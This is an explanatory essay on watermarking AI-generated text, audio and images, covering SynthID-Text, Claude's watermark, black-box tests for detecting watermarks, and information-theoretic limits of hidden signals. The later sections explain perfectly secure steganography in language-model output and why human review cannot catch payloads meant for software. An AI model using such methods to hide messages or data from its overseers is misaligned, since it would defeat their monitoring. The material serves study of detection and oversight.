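The best-known deployed text watermark is Google's. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small knockout tournament. With three rounds, it works as follows:

1. The software scrambles the last four tokens together with the key to produce a seed.
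2. The seed determines three scores for every token in the vocabulary. Each score is 0 or 1.
3. The software draws eight tokens from the model's usual probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them at random.
4. In each pair, the token with the higher first score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The four winners meet under the second score and the last two under the third. The overall winner becomes the next token.

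Google's experiments mostly used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion draws per token, but software can calculate the result directly. On one test model, this made text generation 0.57 percent slower.

A single round shows how the mark arises. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50 percent chance. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws are "grey", so its chance rises to 75 percent. If the scores are reversed, "grey" has the 75 percent chance. If the scores are equal, neither word gains. These cases balance out over many seeds, so each word still appears half the time. But in 62.5 percent of cases the word that appears has a score of 1, compared with 50 percent in unmarked text. The detector averages the scores over all tokens and rounds and checks whether the average is higher than expected for unmarked text.

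Each round uses up some of the model's uncertainty, so later rounds add less evidence than earlier ones.

### When only one word will do

The next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica". If all eight entrants in the tournament are "Mathematica", it wins whatever the scores are, so the result gives the detector no information.

The same calculation gives the strength of the mark for any set of probabilities. After one round, the share of written tokens that score 1 is

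½ + ¼ (1 − Σp²)

where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the candidates. Two equally likely words give 62.5 percent, as before. If the model is 99 percent sure of one word and gives the remaining 1 percent to another, the share is 50.5 percent. The detector can then expect to reach z = 2 after 64 choices of the first kind, but only after about 41,000 of the second.

Code has the same problem, because changing one symbol often breaks a program. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models and found that detection on code was close to chance. Programmers can still choose variable names and the wording of comments, but code offers fewer choices than an essay of the same length.

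### What "non-distortionary" means

Dathathri and colleagues call a watermark non-distortionary if it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average, and they distinguish several strengths of this property. The weakest applies to a single token. Averaged over all possible seeds, each word is as likely as it would be without the mark, as in the "overcast" and "grey" example. A tournament with two entrants per match has this property. Using three or more entrants would make the mark stronger but distort the probabilities.

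A stronger version requires every possible complete response to be as likely as it would be without the watermark, so the software must never use the same seed twice in a response. If the same four tokens came up again, they would push the next word in the same direction, which can send a text into repetitive loops. SynthID-Text therefore keeps a list of the four-token sequences it has already used. When one recurs, the software draws the next token with ordinary randomness and leaves it unmarked.

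The strongest version covers a series of responses, but Google chose the middle version for its main experiments because covering a series would make the mark harder to detect and take more computing.

The middle version gives a strong guarantee that a person who reads one response and doesn't have the key can't detect the watermark. If the pseudorandom numbers are as good as random ones, the marked response is drawn from the same probabilities as an unmarked one, so d′, the measure in signal detection theory of how well someone can tell the two apart, is zero. Post-hoc watermarks can't offer this guarantee because each one changes an original.

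### Twenty million Gemini responses

Google also tested whether the theory holds in the deployed system. It sent a random share of real Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, collecting about 20 million responses. Users' thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher for the marked model, and their thumbs-down rate was 0.02 percent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

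In a smaller study, raters compared marked and unmarked responses to 3,000 questions side by side. The responses came from Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model from Google. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Even with no ties, 3,000 comparisons would leave a margin of error of nearly two percentage points.

These studies measure preference, as most audio tests do. I would normally count that against them, but asking people to pick out the marked item is less useful with text. A marked recording differs from its original only in the mark, while two responses to the same question differ in hundreds of words whether or not either is marked. The Gemini test can show whether a programming mistake or an unlucky key made responses noticeably worse, and 20 million responses are good evidence on that question.

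Nemecek and colleagues also found that, for prose, the watermark changed quality no more than a different random seed did on either of their two models. For code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. A non-distortionary mark should not lower quality on average over all keys, but a provider may use only one key, and that key can by chance lower quality on a particular set of problems.

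### Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would mark the text they write, to comply with European law. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text. The company compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as random for the players, but someone who knows pi could recognise the digits from a record of the game.

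Users can't turn the watermark off. By late 2026 the company had extended it to many older models, as far back as Claude Opus 3, according to the support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On six of the older models, the mark may be missing if a developer changes the default randomness settings.

Anthropic is fairly open about what the mark can't do:

- Short passages contain too few choices for a reliable result.
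- Factual passages and code carry less of the mark than other writing.
- The key finds only Claude's mark, so a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text.
- A complete rewrite removes the mark, although light editing probably doesn't.
- A positive result can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that a press office could put an AI signature on its own press release by having Claude tidy it up. Whether the signature is detectable depends on how much Claude changes. If Claude corrects six commas, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and there is almost nothing to detect. If Claude translates the release, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark even though the content came from a person.

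Outsiders can check only some of Anthropic's assurances. The company promises that it inserts no hidden characters and uses no extra tokens, which anyone can confirm by listing the character codes and counting the tokens. Nemecek and colleagues report that public inspection has so far been consistent with the company's claims.

Anthropic also promises that the mark can't be traced to a user. SynthID-Text as published puts no user information into the text. But a company could give each customer a different key and later check which key matches a document, without adding anything to the text. No outside experiment could distinguish this from a single shared key. I see no evidence that Anthropic does this, but only an audit of its keys could rule it out.

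### A stricter meaning of undetectable

Anthropic calls the pattern "undetectable to the reader". In cryptography, "undetectable" is a much stronger claim. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, define it with a test. A program *D* can send prompts to two models. The first is always the plain model. The second is either the plain model again or a marked version of it, and *D* has to say which. *D* can send any prompts it likes, choose each one in the light of earlier responses, and continue for as long as is computationally feasible. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such program,

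|Pr[D(plain, plain) = 1] − Pr[D(plain, marked) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

An output of 1 means that *D* classifies the second model as marked. The security parameter λ is the length of the key in bits, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. So *D* outputs 1 almost equally often whether or not the model is marked.

A reader judges whether a single response seems natural, while *D* can collect thousands of responses and also knows how the plain model behaves. If a watermark passes this test, readers can't see a difference either, but a watermark that readers can't notice may still fail the test. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) counts the methods of Aaronson and of Kirchenbauer and colleagues as detectable under this definition. Aaronson's method can fail because, when two responses share a phrase, it uses the same random numbers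 after that phrase in both.

Christ and colleagues avoid this by giving every response its own random numbers. The software starts each response with ordinary randomness and keeps a running total, in bits, of how much it has used. A token that had a one in four chance of being chosen adds two bits. Once the total reaches λ bits, the opening is so unlikely to occur again that it can serve as a unique label for the response. From then on, the key, the label and the position in the text determine every choice. The detector has no record of where the label ends, so it tries every possible endpoint.

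If λ is 128 and each token adds an average of two bits of randomness, the first 64 tokens carry no mark. A response with fewer than 128 bits of randomness in total carries no mark. Christ and colleagues prove that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. If a model always gives the same response to a prompt, any change to that response reveals the mark.

In this form, the guarantee requires very long texts. The detector uses a very high threshold to make false alarms negligible, and by my calculation a text with two bits per token would need about 145,000 tokens to reach it, roughly the length of a novel. A practical version would have to accept more false alarms.

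### Asking the same question many times

People can notice some text watermarks by comparing several responses, even if each response looks normal by itself. SynthID-Text and Aaronson's method derive their random numbers from the key and the last few tokens, so two responses that reach the same phrase get the same numbers for the next word. As a result, the responses choose the same next word more often than they would by chance.

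Guo and colleagues tested this with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models that includes a version of Aaronson's watermark. They asked a marked and an unmarked copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, each question ten times. The table shows how often all ten responses were identical.

| Task | Unmarked | Marked, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, short answer | 36% | 99.9% |
| Trivia, with reasoning | 2% | 88% |
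| Trivia, in a fixed data format | 0% | 99% |
| Maths problems, with reasoning | 0% | 8% |
| Maths problems, in a fixed data format | 0% | 23% |

Short answers are affected most because all ten responses start from the same place and end before they can diverge. Longer responses may diverge and then reach the same stock phrase, such as "The answer is", after which the software uses the same random numbers for all of them.

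Although each response is as good as an unmarked one, this is a problem for the many applications that ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. On the short trivia questions, agreement normally predicted fairly well whether an answer was correct. With the watermark on its default settings, agreement predicted correctness no better than chance.

Providers can fix this, but the fixes tend to weaken detection. On maths problems in the fixed format, a detector set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts found 51.6 percent of marked responses when all ten responses shared one key. When each response had its own key, it found 33.1 percent, because testing ten keys gives ten chances of a false match and so requires a stricter threshold. When the software instead avoided using any phrase twice across the ten responses, so many tokens went unmarked that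 the detector found 28.6 percent.

Meta's *TextSeal* switches between two keys at random, which makes responses more varied but somewhat harder to detect. Guo and colleagues calculate that this approach leaves 82 percent of the unwanted agreement at vLLM's default setting. Their own method, SOLO, bases the random numbers partly on words from further back, so responses are less likely to compete for the same phrase. In most of their tests, SOLO kept the responses fully independent and detected more of them than either of the other fixes did.

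Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID-Text also reduces variety between responses, but they found that it balances variety and detection better than Aaronson's method.

An unmarked model can repeat itself, so ten identical answers don't prove that a watermark is present. A tester needs prompts to which watermarked and unmarked models would respond differently. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, designed such tests for three families of watermark. One family reads its random numbers from a fixed list, starting at a random place each time. If the list has 256 starting places, a thousand requests to continue "This is the story of" would produce only about 251 different stories, while an unmarked model would produce a thousand.

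To detect watermarks that depend on the last few tokens, Gloaguen and colleagues have a model complete sentences such as "I bought 3333" with one of four fruits, varying the verb and the digit. An unmarked model may prefer mangoes, but the digit shouldn't affect its choice much. In a marked model, a given digit pushes the choice in the same direction whatever the verb is. The tests worked on seven watermarks that the researchers had installed themselves. They can establish whether a model is marked, but not whether a particular essay carries the mark.

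In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried the fruit test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, and found no watermark in ten configurations. One possible reason is the rule against using the same sequence of tokens twice. If the software also counts the tokens in the prompt, copying "3333" from the prompt switches the watermark off exactly where the test checks for it. Desyatirikov confirmed on an open model that counting the prompt's tokens is enough to make the test miss the watermark while leaving it active elsewhere. It is unknown whether Claude's software works this way.

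Desyatirikov then gave Fable a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and had it write the number without spaces, so that the sequence would be new. Changing the last digit now shifted how often Fable chose its favourite fruit by up to 57 percentage points, compared with up to 7 points for Haiku 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 5, two Claude models that were unmarked at the time.

Under Desyatirikov's plan, this result counted as "inconclusive", even though it looks like a watermark. Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, which broke a condition set in advance. An unmarked open model also showed a 59-point shift in the same test, so some models have odd preferences about digits even without a watermark.

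Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added the mark to Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. Desyatirikov sent Sonnet 5 the same prompts as before. Its shift had risen from 12 points to 47, with no refusals, and the digits shifted its choices in much the same directions as Fable's. A preference for certain digits would not easily explain this increase within one model, although the comparison assumes that Anthropic changed nothing else. Each test took 2,304 responses to an unusual prompt, far more than an ordinary user would compare. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no shift, even though Anthropic lists it as marked, and Desyatirikov cannot explain why.

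## How much can be hidden, and whether software can find it

A hidden signal shares its carrier with everything else in it, much as a voice on a telephone line shares the line with hiss. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, worked out how many bits such a line can carry. If it has a bandwidth of *W* hertz, a signal of power *S* and noise of power *N*, its *capacity* in bits per second is

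C = W log₂(1 + S / N)

No method can reliably send more than this. Well-designed codes come close to it, at least for long messages.

Take the ninth critical band of hearing, from 920 to 1,080 Hz, so that *W* is 160. A steady tone there hides noise that is 23.5 decibels weaker, which is 1/224 of its power. Suppose someone hides a signal at that level, and the receiver treats the tone as noise. The capacity is then 160 × log₂(1 + 1/224), or about 1 bit per second. At that rate, the 136 bits that SynthID puts into an image would take over two minutes. (A receiver could filter out a perfectly steady tone, but not a band of real music.)

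### Writing on dirty paper

Nobody can predict telephone hiss, but the sender of a hidden signal has the whole carrier recording before adding anything to it. In 1983 the information theorist Max Costa proved that this knowledge is enough to cancel the carrier's effect on capacity. He compared it to writing on paper with ink stains. A writer who can see the stains can fit the message around them and make it as readable as on clean paper, even though the reader doesn't know which marks were already there.

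A simplified scheme shows why this is possible. To hide a 0, the sender rounds a sample to the nearest even multiple of 10, and to hide a 1, to the nearest odd multiple. A sample of 1,003 becomes 1,000 to hide a 0 or 1,010 to hide a 1. The receiver rounds each received sample to the nearest multiple of 10, so it still reads the correct bit if later noise shifts the sample by less than 5. The scheme works equally well for a sample of 30,003, and the sender never has to change a sample by more than 10. Costa's proof uses a more efficient version, in which each message has many possible codewords and the sender picks one that suits the carrier.

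So only the noise added after the sender has finished counts as *N*. If that noise is 20 decibels below the hidden signal, *S*/*N* is 100 and the bound for the band is 160 × log₂(101), or about 1,065 bits per second. The 136 bits would now take about an eighth of a second. TU Berlin's *Writing on Dirty Paper (Costa's Theorem)* calls this the most surprising theorem in its branch of information theory, because one would expect the carrier to count as noise.

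Costa assumed that the carrier and the later noise both follow a bell curve. In *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, Cohen and Lapidoth (2002) extended the result to almost any carrier with stable statistics. They also considered an attacker who adapts to the marked file instead of just adding noise. Such an attacker lowers the capacity, but by their formula the loss in the example above is only about a hundredth of a bit per second, because the carrier is much stronger than the mark and the attack.

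The loss can be far larger when the carrier has few possible values. In a drawing with only black and white pixels, an attacker can erase all small changes by rounding every pixel back to black or white. If the mark and the attack are each limited to 1 percent of the carrier's power, a carrier whose values follow a bell curve could hold about half a bit per pixel, but the drawing could hold at most 0.08 bits. Simple graphics would therefore be poor carriers even if people couldn't see marks in them.

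All these bounds apply to very long carriers. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) instead studies what a sender can achieve with a single use of a carrier, and discusses how the results could help design watermarks for AI outputs.

### Payload, visibility and robustness

O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, describe hiding as a game. The hider may change the carrier by at most *D₁*, and an attacker may then change the result by at most *D₂*. The attack can be deliberate, or it can be ordinary compression by someone who has never heard of the mark. In the notation of Cohen and Lapidoth, the capacity per element of the carrier is

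C(D₁, D₂) = max min [ I(V; Y) − I(V; U) ]

Here *U* is the carrier, *V* is the codeword the sender chooses, and *Y* is the file the receiver gets. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another. The maximum is over all ways of hiding within *D₁*, and the minimum is over all attacks within *D₂*. The subtracted term is the number of bits used to match the codeword to the carrier, which carry no information about the message.

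The formula gives the largest payload for any combination of visibility (*D₁*) and robustness (*D₂*). O'Sullivan and Moulin found that finding the best attack is the same mathematical problem as finding the best lossy compression.

An MP3 encoder that is short of bits fills the audio band with rounding noise up to the masked threshold. That noise is as strong as the strongest inaudible mark, so *S*/*N* falls to 1 and the bound drops from 1,065 bits per second to 160. If somebody accepts audible damage and raises the noise tenfold, the bound drops to 22. The hider can regain capacity by making the mark stronger, but then people may hear it.

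The bounds above assume that the attacker can't change any single file by more than *D₂*. Cohen and Lapidoth show that the capacity is zero if the limits on the hider and the attacker apply only on average. An attacker could leave 99 files alone and destroy the hundredth, so no payload, however small, would be reliable in every file.

A picture's lowest-order bits can hold a lot of hidden data, but the data rarely survives changes to the picture. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has three values per pixel, so it has 3,145,728 lowest-order bits. At eight bits per character, that is enough to hold the text of a short novel, but saving the picture as a JPEG would scramble the bits.

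Watermarks that survive editing carry far less data. *SpecGuard* (2025) tested its watermark with 64, 128 and 256 bits. With 128, its decoder read 99 percent of the bits correctly, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was about 43 decibels. Even 256 bits is about one twelve-thousandth of 3,145,728. Some watermarks carry no message and show only whether the mark is there. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) calls these zero-bit watermarks.

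These payloads are far smaller than the formula would allow if an attacker could change the picture only as much as the mark did. The bound would then be about half a bit per value, or 1.5 million bits in the larger picture. One reason for the gap is that ordinary edits can change pixel values enormously. In the tests of SpecGuard, rotating a picture by 45 degrees lowered the PSNR to about 12 decibels, a typical change of 63 steps out of 255, although a viewer would still recognise the picture at once. The decoder then read 82 percent of the bits correctly, where guessing would give 50. After a 90-degree rotation, it read 65 percent correctly.

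Watermark designers could also use the available capacity better. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) argues that they have concentrated on training and network architecture and neglected the coding problem that Shannon and Costa studied. The paper's own design carries about 2.5 times as much data as Pixel Seal, a recent watermark, at similar visual quality.

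*WARP* (2026), a comparison of 32 image watermarks, found that in older methods such as HiDDeN, a larger payload visibly damages the picture. Newer methods largely avoid this, but robustness tends to limit them instead. A large payload is useful mainly for telling customers apart, but customers can compare their copies to find where the marks differ.

The game describes in-generation watermarks less well. No unmarked original exists, so *D₁* doesn't apply, and the limit is the amount of randomness in the model's choices. In *PRoADS*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) hid 57,344 bits in ten seconds of AI-generated audio. After MP3 compression to 64 kilobits per second, 0.15 percent of the bits (about 86) were wrong. The compressed file is 640,000 bits long, so the hidden message is about 9 percent of its size. They tested compression, resampling and changes of tone, but not cutting or deliberate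 attempts to erase the message.

### Traces that software can count

Capacity concerns whether the intended receiver can read the signal, not whether somebody else can discover it. People don't notice changes to the lowest-order bits, but *A Technical Review on Comparison and Estimation of Steganographic Tools* (Bhatt and Savant, 2025) describes these changes as detectable even when the message uses few of those bits.

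*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) uses a simple model in which a carrier consists of independent bits. Each unaltered bit is 1 with probability *p*, and each bit that holds part of the message is 1 with probability *q*. An encrypted message looks random, so *q* is 50 percent. Suppose *p* is 60 percent.

A carrier of one million bits should then contain about 600,000 ones, with a standard deviation of 490. If a message takes up 10,000 of the positions, those positions hold about 5,000 ones instead of 6,000. The total falls by about two standard deviations, a *d′* of 2. If the message takes up every position, the total falls by 100,000, more than 200 standard deviations, so a program with a rough estimate of *p* can detect the message by counting the ones.

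In real pictures, bits depend on one another, and the statistics useful for detection are often relations between neighbouring pixels or between the numbers of pixels with adjacent values. Hiding a message still disturbs these statistics unless the sender reproduces them exactly.

### Relative entropy

A sender who corrects one statistic may disturb another, so a claim of undetectability needs to cover every statistic at once. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition that does. It compares the probability of each possible file *x* when there is no message, P_C(x), with its probability when there is one, P_S(x). The *relative entropy* between them is

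D = Σ P_C(x) log₂( P_C(x) / P_S(x) )

where the sum is over all possible files. *D* is never negative, and it is zero only if every file is exactly as likely with a message as without one. Cachin calls a system perfectly secure if *D* is zero.

*D* limits how well any detector can work. For example, a detector that never flags a file without a message must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the files with messages. If *D* is 1 bit, it misses at least half of them, and if *D* is 0.1, at least 93 percent. If *D* is zero, every detector flags files with and without messages at the same rate.

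A relative entropy of zero is a stronger guarantee than the one Christ and colleagues give for text watermarks, which applies only to programs that finish in a feasible time. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a detector here, and neither does human attention, since a person looking at the file is one more detector. Pooling many files doesn't help either, provided that the sequence of files also looks ordinary. Ker warns that it may not. For instance, if someone posts the same photograph twice with different messages hidden in it, each copy could pass by itself, but the pair would still look odd.

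### The square-root law

A sender who doesn't know the carrier's exact statistics leaves a small error at each altered place. In Ker's model, hiding *m* bits in a carrier of *n* bits shifts the count by an amount that grows with *m*, while the count's random variation grows only with √*n*. The relative entropy is therefore roughly proportional to *m*²/*n*, so to keep the risk of detection constant, the sender can increase the message only in proportion to √*n*.

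*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) illustrates this *square-root law* with a carrier four times as large, which can hold a message only twice as long at the same risk of detection. In the example above, the count for a carrier of four million bits has a standard deviation of 980. A 20,000-bit message shifts the count by 2,000, about two standard deviations, as before. A 40,000-bit message, which uses the same share of the carrier as the original 10,000 bits, shifts it by about four standard deviations.

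The law applies to a collection of files as well as to a single one. Someone with 100 files of a million bits each can hide a total of 100,000 bits, 1,000 in each file, at the original risk. If the sender keeps hiding 10,000 in each, a program that pools all the files will find a shift of about 20 standard deviations. Ker concludes that engineers should be wary of measuring hidden messages in bits per pixel, because a rate that is safe in one picture becomes unsafe over many.

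Ker's slides also report experiments in which the performance of then-current detectors followed the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for carriers in which each element depends on the one before. Such carriers are closer to real pictures than independent bits are. Ker also showed that the secret key must grow at least in proportion to the message, or the safe payload shrinks further.

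The law has exceptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points out that in some models of steganography the safe payload grows in direct proportion to the size of the carrier. It attributes the difference to disagreement about which methods of hiding are realistic. A picture's content also matters, as well as its size, because texture helps hide a message from software as it does from people. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) warns that the law isn't usable as it stands, because a uniform picture hides a message from software much less well than a textured one.

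### When the sender knows the carrier exactly

If the sender can match the carrier's statistics perfectly, the square-root law no longer applies, and the safe payload is proportional to the size of the carrier. Wang and Moulin proved this in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* for carriers with independent elements. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended perfect security to carriers in which each element depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The payload in that case is close to the carrier's entropy, which is the number of bits of randomness in it. For example, if a language model's text has two bits of entropy per token, 1,000 tokens could hold up to 2,000 bits.

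These results seemed to have little practical use for photographs and human writing. Nobody can write down the probability of every photograph a camera might take. In Scientific American's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data at Binghamton University, says that for digital media "you will never have that real model."

A generative model computes the probability of each possible next token, and anyone who runs the model can read these probabilities. Normally, random numbers pick the token. A watermark replaces them with numbers derived from a key, and steganography replaces them with an encrypted message.

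Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved which ways of hiding a message in a model's output are perfectly secure. Their result uses a *coupling*, a table of joint probabilities for two random quantities that leaves the probabilities of each one unchanged. Suppose one encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a model gives "overcast" a 50 percent chance and "grey" and "windy" 25 percent each. In one coupling, 0 always goes with "overcast", and 1 goes with "grey" or "windy" equally often. Each word appears exactly as often as before, and the word reveals the bit. In another coupling, the word is independent of the bit, which is just as secure but conveys nothing.

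"Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling" proves that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message with the carrier. Among such methods, those whose coupling has the least entropy convey the most information. The useful coupling above has 1.5 bits of entropy and the useless one has 2.5. The difference is the one bit of message that the useful coupling conveys.

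Finding the best coupling takes too much computation for large problems, so the researchers used an approximation that reduces the payload but not the security. They tested it on the language model GPT-2, a speech generator called WaveRNN and a generator of very small images. In each case, the measured relative entropy was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods had values many orders of magnitude higher. At its largest setting, the new method also used more of the available randomness than the earlier ones on all three generators, but it took about ten times as long as running the model. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) argues that the method gets some bits of the message wrong and is too slow to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary.

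Schroeder de Witt and colleagues state that 30 seconds of generated speech could hide 225 kilobytes, and Scientific American repeats the figure, but it is too high. The researchers report that WaveRNN's speech has 0.35 bits of entropy per sample. At 24,000 samples a second, 30 seconds of speech contain only about 252,000 bits of entropy, or 31 kilobytes. They probably meant 225 kilobits.

### Whether the assumptions hold

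The proof compares files that carry messages with files from the same model that don't, but a real observer compares them with whatever people normally send in that setting. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Improving Imperceptibility and Capacity in Practical Generative Text* (2024) uses relative entropy to show that even if the text matches the model exactly, any gap between the model's output and normal text in that setting remains. A page of GPT-2's prose would stand out in a family group chat, although no test could tell whether that page held a message.

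This assumption is most realistic where everybody expects AI output, as in a chatbot's replies. Even there, the model's published probabilities may not fully describe its normal output to a company that watermarks all the model's text, because the company can use its key to detect a pattern that ordinary responses should have. A hidden message that takes over the choice of tokens would disturb this pattern, so the company might notice that a long text lacks the watermark.

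Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also assume that the file arrives unaltered and that the observer only watches. Text often does arrive unaltered, but many platforms recompress images and sound. A message hidden in the exact sample values of generated speech would probably not survive conversion to MP3. An observer who rewrites every text can also destroy messages without detecting them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues leave the problem of files altered in transit to future work and suggest drawing on error-correction methods. Yan and colleagues, whose audio messages do survive compression, call their method provably secure, but their argument relies on a proof for a similar earlier method, and they report no detection test.

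The sender and receiver must also have shared a secret key over a secure channel, and the receiver needs the same model and context to reproduce the model's probabilities. Two people can easily meet these requirements if they plan ahead, but not if they have never been in contact. The proof also covers only the file. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* mentions that somebody could find the steganography app on the user's phone.

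Within these limits, the result is about as strong as a security result can be. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical detection "carries little value" under Cachin's assumptions. A detector would need other evidence, such as a key the sender lacks, odd behaviour around the message, or a model that writes unlike anyone else in the conversation.

### Noticed by people, detected by software

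People can notice the feature that carries an undetectable signal, such as a word, without knowing that it means anything. If they could also tell files with the signal from ordinary ones, their judgment would be a successful test, and the signal would be detectable. In the table, "notice" therefore means to notice only the feature, and "software" means programs without the key.

| | Software can detect the signal | Software cannot detect the signal |
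|---|---|---|
| People notice the feature that carries it | The visible Gemini mark on the Maduro picture, before its maker cropped it | An ordinary sentence, used no more often than usual, that two people have agreed means "yes" |
| People do not notice it | A long message in the lowest-order bits of a photograph | A message in the sample values of generated speech, if the assumptions of perfect security hold |

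## What human review of AI-generated media can and cannot catch

Many organisations have a person check AI outputs before anyone publishes them or acts on them. Such a check protects against hidden signals only if three premises hold:

1. Everything that matters in an output is present in what people perceive.
2. Reviewers notice what they perceive.
3. What reviewers do not notice does not affect their judgement.

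Hidden payloads contradict premise 1 outright. The evidence on premise 2 is mixed, and the known exceptions to premise 3 are small.

### Visible harm and payloads for software

Much of the harm that AI-generated media can do depends on somebody seeing, hearing or reading it. A fake picture of a president in custody misleads people because they look at it, and a threatening letter frightens people because they read it. A reviewer perceives the same things and is in a good position to judge them. (Reviewers may still lack facts. The Maduro picture alone could not tell anybody whether US forces had released a photograph that day.)

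Hidden data meant for software works even if no one perceives it. Suppose an employee hides a company's customer list in the lowest-order bits of an AI-generated picture of a beach. The reviewer sees a beach, judges the visible content correctly, and approves the picture. With more time or a larger screen, the reviewer might at most notice some faint noise, but would never see the list.

Other changes carry no message but alter what a program does with the file. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) shows an altered photograph of a vase of flowers that an image classifier confidently labels a cat. Such an attack can work even if no colour value changes by more than 2 steps out of 255. A reviewer can correctly say that the picture shows a vase and still not know how the classifier will label it. If an output will also go to another program,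 somebody has to check how that program reads it.

### How well people recognise AI-generated media

Few experiments have people look for hidden signals, but many have them judge whether a picture, voice or text came from an AI system. The latter experiments test premise 2, because the clues are not hidden.

The meta-analysis *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* combines 56 papers with 86,155 participants. An earlier version, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

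| Medium | Average accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% |
| All | 56% | 49–62% |

The earlier title overstates the evidence. All the intervals include 50 percent, but the one for audio also includes 80 percent, which would be quite good. The researchers finished searching for papers in October 2024, and generators have improved since.

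*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people could identify AI-generated media better than chance. Ramos also extracted 34 estimates of accuracy. Only 8 were reliably above 50 percent, including all 3 for voices but only 2 of the 24 for text.

That count understates people's ability because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of raters and ignored how many items each one judged. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy. With a sample size of two, the interval extends down to about 33 percent, so the result wasn't classed as better than chance.

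People's accuracy at identifying AI-generated pictures varies widely. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* describes an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people judged about 287,000 pictures and were right 62 percent of the time. They did best with portraits and struggled with landscapes. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study of 50,444 people who recognised 76 percent of synthetic photographs and 74 percent of real ones, and another of 3,002 people who scored slightly below 50 percent on images. In one of the studies that Ramos reviewed, people recognised 64 percent of AI-generated pictures overall but only 29 percent of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev. A reviewer's accuracy with one generator is therefore a poor predictor of their accuracy with another.

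*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 172 people, aged 18 to 30, on faces and voices. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds and heard each voice once. They correctly classified 65.5 percent of the faces (d′ = 0.85) and 54.0 percent of the voices (d′ = 0.20). In the meta-analysis, by contrast, people did better on audio than on images. The difference may be because the voices in this study were good clones of real speakers.

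People who did well with faces were hardly any better than others with voices, so an organisation can't assume that a good picture reviewer will also be a good audio reviewer. Confidence weakly predicted accuracy for faces and didn't predict it for voices. Participants leaned towards answering "real", although they knew that some items were synthetic. People who don't know this may do much worse. Ramos describes a small experiment in which women exchanged messages with either a person or a chatbot. They identified their partner correctly 85 percent of the time if the researchers had told them it might be a chatbot, and 52 percent if not.

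### Readers who know the style

Most readers can't recognise AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions with 50 to 52 percent accuracy. It also cites a study of poetry in which readers were right 46.6 percent of the time and preferred the AI's rhythm. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements about news texts, and their ratings of human and AI writing differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. A sample of that size roughly rules out an average accuracy much above 52 percent.

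Participants in the news study improved over their first 15 to 20 texts. After about 30, their accuracy fell and they increasingly answered "fake", which looks like fatigue. The average participant made only about two judgements, so this pattern comes from a few persistent volunteers, but it is a concern for moderators who judge hundreds of items a day.

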